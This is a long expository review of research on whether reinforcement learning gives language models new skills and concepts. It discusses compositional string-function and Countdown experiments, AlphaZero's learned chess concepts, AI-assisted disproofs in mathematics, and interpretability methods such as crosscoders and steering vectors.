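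Curves that don't cross are also ambiguous, since the base model might catch up if given more attempts. The most informative tasks are those the base model fails even after thousands of attempts, although it can perform each step separately. Researchers know of few such problems in standard mathematics benchmarks.

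## Building new skills out of old ones

To find out whether RL can teach a model to combine its skills in new ways, researchers need to know which skills it already had. They can't determine this from a commercial model's pretraining data, which is too large and usually secret. Several groups have therefore invented tasks the model could not have seen, taught it the individual steps, and then run RL on problems that combine those steps.

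### Nesting functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "aab" into "ab". Another function, func_15, puts a pair of marks around every letter. To work out func_15(func_16("aab")), a model has to apply func_16 and then apply func_15 to the result, which gives "«a»«b»".

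The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions separately. The model solved problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function name meant. In the RL stage, the model earned a reward only for a correct final string. The RL problems and the test problems used different groups of these functions.

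RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% for two nested functions and near zero for three. After RL on two-function problems, the model reached 64% on new pairs of functions. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to nearly 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although no training problem had more than two.

The pass@k curves depended on the depth of nesting. With one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. With more functions, the gap widened as attempts increased. At five, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The starting model could already solve some two-function problems, so RL had successes to reinforce from the beginning, and learning to solve these problems helped the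 model solve harder ones.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT, on the same two-function problems, repeatedly sampling solutions from the model and training it to reproduce the correct ones. The resulting model reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar difference for a model pretrained on chains of symbol-rewriting steps. Rejection fine-tuning helped early and then levelled off, while the RL-trained model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Demonstrations from a stronger teacher might still work in both cases, since they could show the model correct combinations that it seldom produces itself.

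The skill carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown, but had no RL training on the game, solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on nested string functions, it solved 35%. RL on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%. A model that had practised nesting but never learned the basic steps of Countdown failed completely.

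The kinds of mistakes changed too. Before RL, more than half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for instance by analysing only one function, and more than a third misread its structure. After RL on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

Another, less dramatic explanation for these changes is that RL partly restored the model's earlier ability to handle nested functions and extended it to unfamiliar ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost certainly seen a great deal of code with nested function calls in pretraining. Fine-tuning it on problems with a single function could then have trained it to respond as if every problem had only one.

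### When knowing the parts is not enough

Qu found that a model can master every step and still learn nothing from RL. In the digit-string task, F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry (8 + 3 becomes 1). Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem mixes the two operations, and an attempt earns a reward only if every intermediate string is right.

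Qu fine-tuned three small models either on F alone or on F and G separately. Some copies then received 100 or 300 examples of mixed problems, and every copy went through the same RL. The table gives the percentage of 150 new problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after RL. The figures after RL are averages over three runs.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
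|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Models that had learned only F never improved during RL. Two of the three models that had mastered both operations didn't improve either, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. After a hundred mixed examples, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 6.4% to 45.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 54.8% to 97.9% for Gemma.

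Gemma is the exception in the fourth row. It had solved none of the 150 test problems before RL, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. RL raised its single-attempt score to 47.6%. Its score with 64 attempts was only slightly higher, so the trained model must have solved about half of the problems almost every time and the other half never.

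Qu distinguishes three regimes by how often the model solves complete problems and how often it succeeds at each step alone. In the amplification regime, the model already solves complete problems sometimes, and ordinary RL makes it more reliable. A composition-limited model can carry out every step but almost never combines them, so it may first need examples of combinations, easier problems or partial credit. An acquisition-limited model lacks at least one step and has to learn it, for instance from mid-training or SFT.

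The results support measuring complete solutions much more strongly than measuring separate steps. Models that could almost never perform G alone improved a lot once they had solved a few complete problems, while two models that performed both operations perfectly gained nothing. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the steps separately improves predictions. The models and tasks were also far simpler than those in real RL training.

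*Select and Improve* (2026) describes another failure, on problems that chain several calculations in modular arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts produced large gains when SFT had included two-part chains, but no gains when SFT had included no chains, even though the model could do each calculation. The paper notes the tension with the results on nested functions. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas RL in this experiment started with three-part chains.

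### Problems just out of reach

These experiments started from models whose training history was unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the pretraining too in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

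They then ran RL on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty, the easiest with 7 to 10 operations and the hardest with 17 to 20. On problems with up to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range they trained on. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could still solve, consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. These gains disappeared when the training problems were much easier or much harder.

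This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since many of them used mathematics that the base models already knew well. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves.

They also tested how much a model needs to know about a new setting, such as a zoo instead of a school, before RL can transfer its skills there. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. When the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the transfer failed. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. So simple examples were enough, but the model needed a fair number of them, since 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million.

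Zhang and colleagues then compared the structure of correct solutions in the new setting with that of solutions in the familiar one. For problems with up to ten operations, the models mostly reused familiar structures. For longer problems, more of the solutions had new structures.

### A long plateau and a sudden rise

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that a model could not solve at all. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010. The model writes a program to sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The program can remove a colour from the front of the strip, add one at the end, and send the robot along different routes. Sun and colleagues invented both the programming language and the puzzles, so no model had seen either.

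In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept robots whose tape contained a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL made no progress because no attempt passed every test case.

The researchers next rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with less than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Continuing from that point, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly every test puzzle.

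Researchers call such a late, sudden improvement grokking. Steady growth from a tiny success rate produces a similar curve, so the improvement is not necessarily a moment of discovery. A rate that starts at 0.01% and doubles every 50 steps is still below 1% after 300 steps and above 40% after 600. The experiment is important because of its starting point. The model had failed 12,800 times in a row, which is compatible with an average success rate of at most about one in 4,300. RL alone made no progress from there, but partial credit made the complete solution reachable.

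Partial credit didn't work on a harder family of puzzles. The share of test cases passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the target puzzles. Training on pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model for the tape sequences, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

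Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After separately practising features such as moving containers and gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions under which the motion repeats exactly.

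*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark, showed much weaker results on problems that combined skills. After RL, models often scored above 69% on each skill separately but usually failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new plan. On both benchmarks, models improved almost not at all on problems that called for a new strategy.

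### Practising the parts or the whole

If the parts of a task are easy to check, one approach is to run RL on the parts and hope that the model will combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with operations on data structures. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

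RL on single steps improved those steps but did little for sequences of them, while RL on sequences improved both. The difference was largest on problems that split into branches whose results the model had to merge at the end. All the models could do the single steps in these problems almost perfectly, but models trained only on single steps soon fell to near-zero accuracy as the problems grew longer.

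Part of the reason is that errors add up over a long sequence, as they do in imitation learning. Long problems can also lead to situations that single-step practice rarely covers. These problems don't arise when going from whole sequences to single steps, because a model that completes a whole sequence must normally have got the first step right.

He and colleagues also tried SFT on worked solutions written by a program. Unlike the data in rejection fine-tuning, these solutions were correct by construction and did not depend on what the model could already do. The model did well on problems of the length it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, where RL did better. RL on sequences helped only modestly when a test problem needed a skill missing from the training, such as working in several dimensions.

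Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, use string functions like those in the nesting experiment and distinguish skills, such as reversing a string, from routing, the choice of which earlier result each step uses. When they removed one skill or routing pattern from the RL data, performance recovered only when they added combinations that used it, not isolated examples of it. They got the best results when SFT covered every skill within worked combinations and RL then concentrated on combinations that SFT had not included.

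These findings limit the argument that a model can progress from easy problems to hard ones. Improving at single steps is often not enough, so training also needs intermediate problems that give the model practice at combining those steps.

The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) is heavy on the right because each operation is nested in the right side of the previous one. During RL, models mastered shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees that were heavy on the right. They did learn to solve problems with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes not seen in training, so they were not just repeating familiar solutions.

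### Preparing a model for RL

Whether RL works can also depend on a model's general reasoning habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL on two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Both models started with similarly low scores on Countdown, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

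Before RL, Qwen already often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, and it sometimes set intermediate goals or worked backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of this. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used these strategies, and then repeated the RL. This time, Llama improved as much as Qwen.

The examples worked equally well when all their final answers were wrong. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't help, so Llama needed the habits, not just longer examples. When the examples included all four habits, RL then strengthened checking and backtracking, which helped in this game, and the other two became rarer.

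This is good evidence that imitation can supply something RL needs, though it comes from one game and two small models. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result without Countdown examples, by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits. This is a form of mid-training, and it suggests that mid-training can serve to make the behaviour RL needs common enough to appear during RL.

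Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between mid-training and RL by dividing a fixed amount of compute between them, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems in that range, mid-training with little RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a modest amount of mid-training followed by RL with most of the compute worked better. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

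Developers now use mid-training on a much larger scale to prepare models for work as software agents. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 500 billion additional tokens. The data consisted mostly of whole code repositories and records of how programmers had changed them, and about 10% showed agents at work. After the same SFT, the model with mid-training fixed 62.8% of the real software bugs in a multilingual test set at the first attempt, compared with 55.8% for the model without it. With three attempts, the mid-trained model fixed 77.0%, compared with 72.3% for the other.

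The higher score with three attempts suggests that RL would have more successes to build on, but these comparisons stopped after SFT, so they did not measure what RL added. Singhal and colleagues kept the share of agent examples small partly because a mixture made mostly of such examples would resemble SFT, and very long SFT can reduce a model's later gains from RL.

### Is a new combination a new concept?

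Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. Their model learned a new skill by that definition. People also learn much of what they know this way. A child who can subtract, multiply and compare numbers still has to learn long division, and we would call that a new skill.

The breadth of the transfer strengthens this case, because a model that had only memorised particular pairs of functions would not have improved on functions outside the RL data, on deeper nesting or on Countdown. The model seems to have learned a general procedure of evaluating the innermost function first and passing each result outward. If concepts are abilities, this procedure could reasonably count as a concept.

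However, none of these experiments shows RL supplying a missing part. Models did not learn G from practising F, they failed in settings that pretraining had hardly covered, and they made almost no progress on problems that needed a different strategy. A combination is also limited by its parts. For example, no single sequence of F and G swaps the first two digits of every string, because F preserves the circular order of the digits and G only adds to them. Some sequence does turn 48213 into 84213, since adding 3 often enough can change any digit into any other, but that sequence would be a solution for this number, not a general way to swap digits.

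The small amount of training needed also counts against the stronger claim. In Qu's experiment, training on 100 mixed examples raised Gemma's success rate within 64 attempts from zero to 63.3%, before any RL. Like LIMA's 30 dialogues, that is very little data for learning a skill from scratch. The models could probably already follow a series of instructions and needed only a cue to do so here.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the models already had a general ability to combine steps. All of them had been trained on some kind of combination before RL. Llama and Qwen were pretrained on ordinary text and code, and even the models that Zhang and colleagues pretrained from scratch were trained on problems with up to ten operations. RL extended that ability to new parts and longer problems, in some cases well beyond what the starting model could solve in a thousand attempts.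 To show that RL can create the ability itself, researchers would need to start with a model that can do the individual steps but has never been trained on any combination of them.

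## Ideas new to humans in games and mathematics

RL experiments on language models start from networks that have already learned a great deal in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell whether RL taught a model a new concept or drew out one it already had. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead began with random parameters and the rules of chess, and it never saw a human game. By playing against itself, it became strong enough to beat both top human players and the best earlier chess programs.

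The most famous idea to come from a machine is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues call it "an exceptionally strong, novel idea" in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). But AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had first learned from human games, so move 37 can't show what RL does without them.

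### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to match the move probabilities produced by the search and to predict the game's actual result.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and spends 480 of its 800 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for the move towards 60%. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

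In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that chess players would recognise. They calculated quantities such as king safety for about 100,000 positions from human games, often with formulas from the conventional chess program Stockfish. They then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict each quantity from the activity in one layer of AlphaZero's network. If a probe also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form.

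The researchers repeated the probing for every layer and at many points in training. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy was low on the untrained network and stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. The values AlphaZero assigned to the pieces also became similar to those people use. The number and type of pieces influenced its evaluation of a position first, and king safety and mobility became important later. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it adopted several standard opening moves.

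Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results, and he described a similar order. The version at 16,000 training steps valued the pieces only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. Later versions were better at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

Some of AlphaZero's finer preferences depended on chance. After the opening moves known as the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs ended with a preference of about 90% for one reply, and the other two with a strong preference for another. Experts consider the two replies about equally good. The basic concepts AlphaZero learned, by contrast, seem to follow from the game itself.

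A probe shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study by Schut and colleagues, reports a more direct test of use. The network solved more puzzles on a strategic theme when the researchers shifted its activity in the direction that represented that theme. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that RL can form concepts in the sense of internal representations, because the representations were largely missing at the start, they appeared during training, and some of them influenced the choice of move.

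### Concepts missing from human games

Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that people did not already have. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. These positions therefore probably involved something that AlphaZero had learned late.

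For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with several it rejected. They looked for a concept vector, a direction in the network's activity that consistently separated the chosen continuation from the others. Suppose three numbers describe the activity, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen continuation and (2, 1, 3) in a rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives these scores of 5 and 1, so it separates them. The real layers had up to 16,384 numbers, and the method favoured vectors that used only a few of them.

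Many such vectors apply to just one position or represent an idea that people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. To rule out general improvement, they compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
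- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

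Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

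In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance and attack it, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage.

The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to expect counterintuitive moves, and they call the result a proof of concept. The novelty filter is also indirect. It compares AlphaZero's internal representations of sampled games, so an idea that players know but rarely use could pass it.

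Even the concepts that looked new often combined familiar elements, such as provoking a weakness and giving up material. In this way they resemble the new combinations that language models learned in the experiments with nested functions. Unlike those models, AlphaZero had also learned the elements through RL.

### What chess offers that language does not

A chess player has few options at each turn. White has 20 possible first moves, and most of the 4,672 move outputs in AlphaZero's network are illegal in any given position. Even random play produces some wins and losses, so an untrained network gets useful feedback immediately. But a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, thousands of times in a row, so it needs pretraining before RL has any successes to reinforce.

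AlphaZero also encourages unlikely moves during self-play by mixing random noise into the network's move probabilities, with a weight of 25% (McGrath et al., 2021 preprint). In a position with 30 legal moves, the noise adds an average of 0.8 percentage points to each move's probability. The search can therefore try a good move that the network had almost ruled out. Standard RLVR has no comparable way to make a language model try an unlikely idea, as opposed to an unlikely token.

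The rules of chess determine the exact result of every move and who wins, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. RLVR comes closest to this in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can verify every step. Tests may miss errors in a program, and checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. For many other uses of language, no reliable checker exists.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, because AlphaZero's opponent is always about as strong as AlphaZero, so its games keep producing both wins and losses. RLVR usually uses a fixed set of problems. As the model improves, more of them become too easy to learn from, and developers have to supply harder ones.

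The most important difference is probably the search. *AlphaZe∗∗*, a study of similar programs for games with hidden information, calls the combination of RL and tree search a key element of AlphaZero's success. At every move, the search gives the network a target that is usually better than its own first choice. In ordinary RLVR, the model learns from its own complete attempts, with one score for each. It can imitate the best attempt in a group but has no better one to learn from. Developers can add search to RL on language, but language has far more possible continuations to explore, and partial solutions are harder to judge.

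AlphaZero thus proves that RL can create concepts, but under conditions that RLVR only partly meets.

### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 2026, language models began to produce results that mathematicians considered important in their own right. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof and nine mathematicians' views on it.

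Until then, the best construction was Erdős's square grid. It works because some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and rescaling the grid turns that distance into 1. The number of unit distances grows slightly faster than n, as a power of n whose exponent approaches 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

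The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, one of the nine, put the gain at about 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, according to The Decoder. The exact maximum is still unknown.

Points on a grid correspond to a simple number system, the Gaussian integers, and mathematicians had considered replacing it with a more complex one. Sawin explains that this looked unpromising because every number system gives essentially the same result if one keeps the system fixed and uses more and more prime numbers, as Erdős did. The model instead fixed the primes and used a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, had thought of increasing the complexity but found the idea daunting.

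Most of the tools were already known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and other researchers had used such sequences in coding theory and sphere packing. Alon and colleagues say the main novelty is the two lemmas that connect these tools to the distance problem. One of those lemmas adapts an earlier argument.

The nine mathematicians drew different conclusions from this:

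- Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas".
- Thomas Bloom called the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.
- Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group of suitable experts would have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But without that proof, they would have had no particular reason to try.

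Timothy Gowers proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. In this case, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspected few other hints were needed. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture of Erdős would have needed many more. He also expected AI to soon produce results that would be harder to explain away.

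### The Jacobian conjecture and the October results

Monash Lens reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

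The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Under the conjecture, any such map that never merges points very close together never merges any points at all. The counterexample is a map on lists of three numbers that meets this condition but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

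Anyone can check the example in minutes, but it was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao notes that about 1,300 coefficients must vanish for the map to meet the condition. The map consists of three polynomials, each with at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example.

Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can come from three such pairs, depending on which factor is the linear one, so three inputs give the same output. A small change to the polynomials leaves it clear which factor is which, so nearby inputs give different outputs.

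These ingredients are old, but it is surprising that a suitable slice of the space of such pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfying geometric account of this equivalence. The explanation came after the discovery and does not show how the model arrived at its example.

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, from Retraction Watch, reports that in October OpenAI released manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate would be low on a benchmark but is high for research problems, and it makes luck an implausible explanation for the model's discoveries.

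### Which stage supplied the ideas?

These results show that the complete systems can produce ideas new to mathematicians, but not which stage of training the ideas came from. The models had almost certainly gone through extensive pretraining and extensive RL, and they used a lot of computation while working on the problems. People chose the problems and, in the case of the Jacobian conjecture, worked with the model.

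The unit distance proof is consistent with pretraining having supplied the tools and RL having taught the model to use them persistently. The relevant theory was in the published literature. Shankar observed that the model tried a vast range of ideas in its chain of thought and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Bloom and Tsimerman also thought the model's patience gave it an advantage. RL on long problems rewards such persistence, but a base model that has read many mathematical arguments might also show some of it.

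A proof's use of familiar ideas does not show that reinforcement learning only elicited an ability the base model already had, because a model that can manage each step may almost never complete them all. If a base model had a 1% chance of coming up with the idea in each of Gowers's three hints on its own, and then a 1% chance of completing the technical work, it would find the proof only once in 100 million attempts.

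McGrath and colleagues were able to compare AlphaZero with the random network it started from. An equivalent test for a language model would give the base model the same problems, prompts and computing budget as the finished model. OpenAI's 4,000 problems would suit this test because they include failures as well as successes. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, so checking the answers would also be easier than usual.

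## What changes inside the network

If a concept is an internal representation, researchers can look for new concepts by comparing a network before and after RL. Unlike AlphaZero's randomly initialized network, a base language model already has many representations, so researchers have to distinguish new representations from existing ones that have grown stronger or now serve a different function.

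### Features, steering vectors and crosscoders

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads or writes. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists, so that the further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers call these directions features.

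One way to find a feature is to compare averages. Suppose a layer's activations are just three numbers, which average (1, 4, 2) in sentences that express doubt and (1, 1, 2) in text generally. The difference, (0, 3, 0), points towards doubt. Researchers can use it as a steering vector by adding it to the activations while the model writes. If the text then expresses more doubt, the direction influences what the model does and isn't just correlated with it.

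Researchers can find features without choosing them in advance by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each list of activations from a few entries in a dictionary of thousands of directions. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Each entry in its dictionary has a single strength for a given token but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction has a length of zero, the entry helps rebuild only the trained model's activations, so it looks like a concept that training added.

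That appearance is often wrong, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues found when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). The standard crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of its directions. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. If the only other term in the loss is the squared error, the loss is lowest when the length is 0.85 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The crosscoder then lists the concept as new, although the base model represents it weakly. It can also list one concept twice, once for each model, because this adds no more to the loss than a single shared entry does.

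Minder and colleagues checked whether each supposedly new feature helped explain the base model's activations. They found that most of the 3,176 features the standard crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model were not specific to it. A crosscoder that kept a fixed number of the strongest features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided both errors. It still found features specific to the chat model, including one that responds when a user states something false and several for refusing requests. However, this version can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text.

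### Most features are shared

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT and RL. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with each method on the same data. The base and trained models shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL changed features more gradually and preserved more of the base model's structure.

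They then took questions that the RL-trained model answered correctly and the base model did not. They looked for features that were more active in the RL-trained model on these questions in every task. Disabling these few features made the RL-trained model worse. Amplifying them in the base model improved its answers, even on tasks that were not used to select them. Part of RL's benefit therefore came from amplifying features that the base model could already use.

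Their crosscoder has the same penalty on length that Minder and colleagues criticise. This penalty makes shared features look new, so it doesn't weaken the finding that most features are shared. But some of the specialised features may be artefacts, which makes the comparison between SFT and RL less certain.

### A direction with a new job

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version of it fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The fine-tuned model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran the same text through both models and recorded the tenth layer's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. To get a steering vector for each model, they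 averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the rest of the text.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Unrelated vectors in a space this large almost always score close to 0. Adding either vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

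This is evidence that training reused an existing representation, but it doesn't show that the base model already knew how to backtrack. The base model was reading text in which another model was about to change its approach, and its activations contained some information about that situation. Only the distilled model used this information to change approach. The base model already had the concept if a concept is just a direction in its activations, but if the concept is the ability to notice a failing approach and respond, at least the responding was new.

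The direction was also active in many passages without backtracking, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Because SFT produced the distilled model, the experiment shows what imitation can reuse, and RL may reuse something different.

### Steering a base model through a problem

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested RL-trained models as well. They asked how much of a trained model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model, in three steps:

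1. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by their activations.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's next token.
3. They let the base model write a solution while the trained model followed along. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model.

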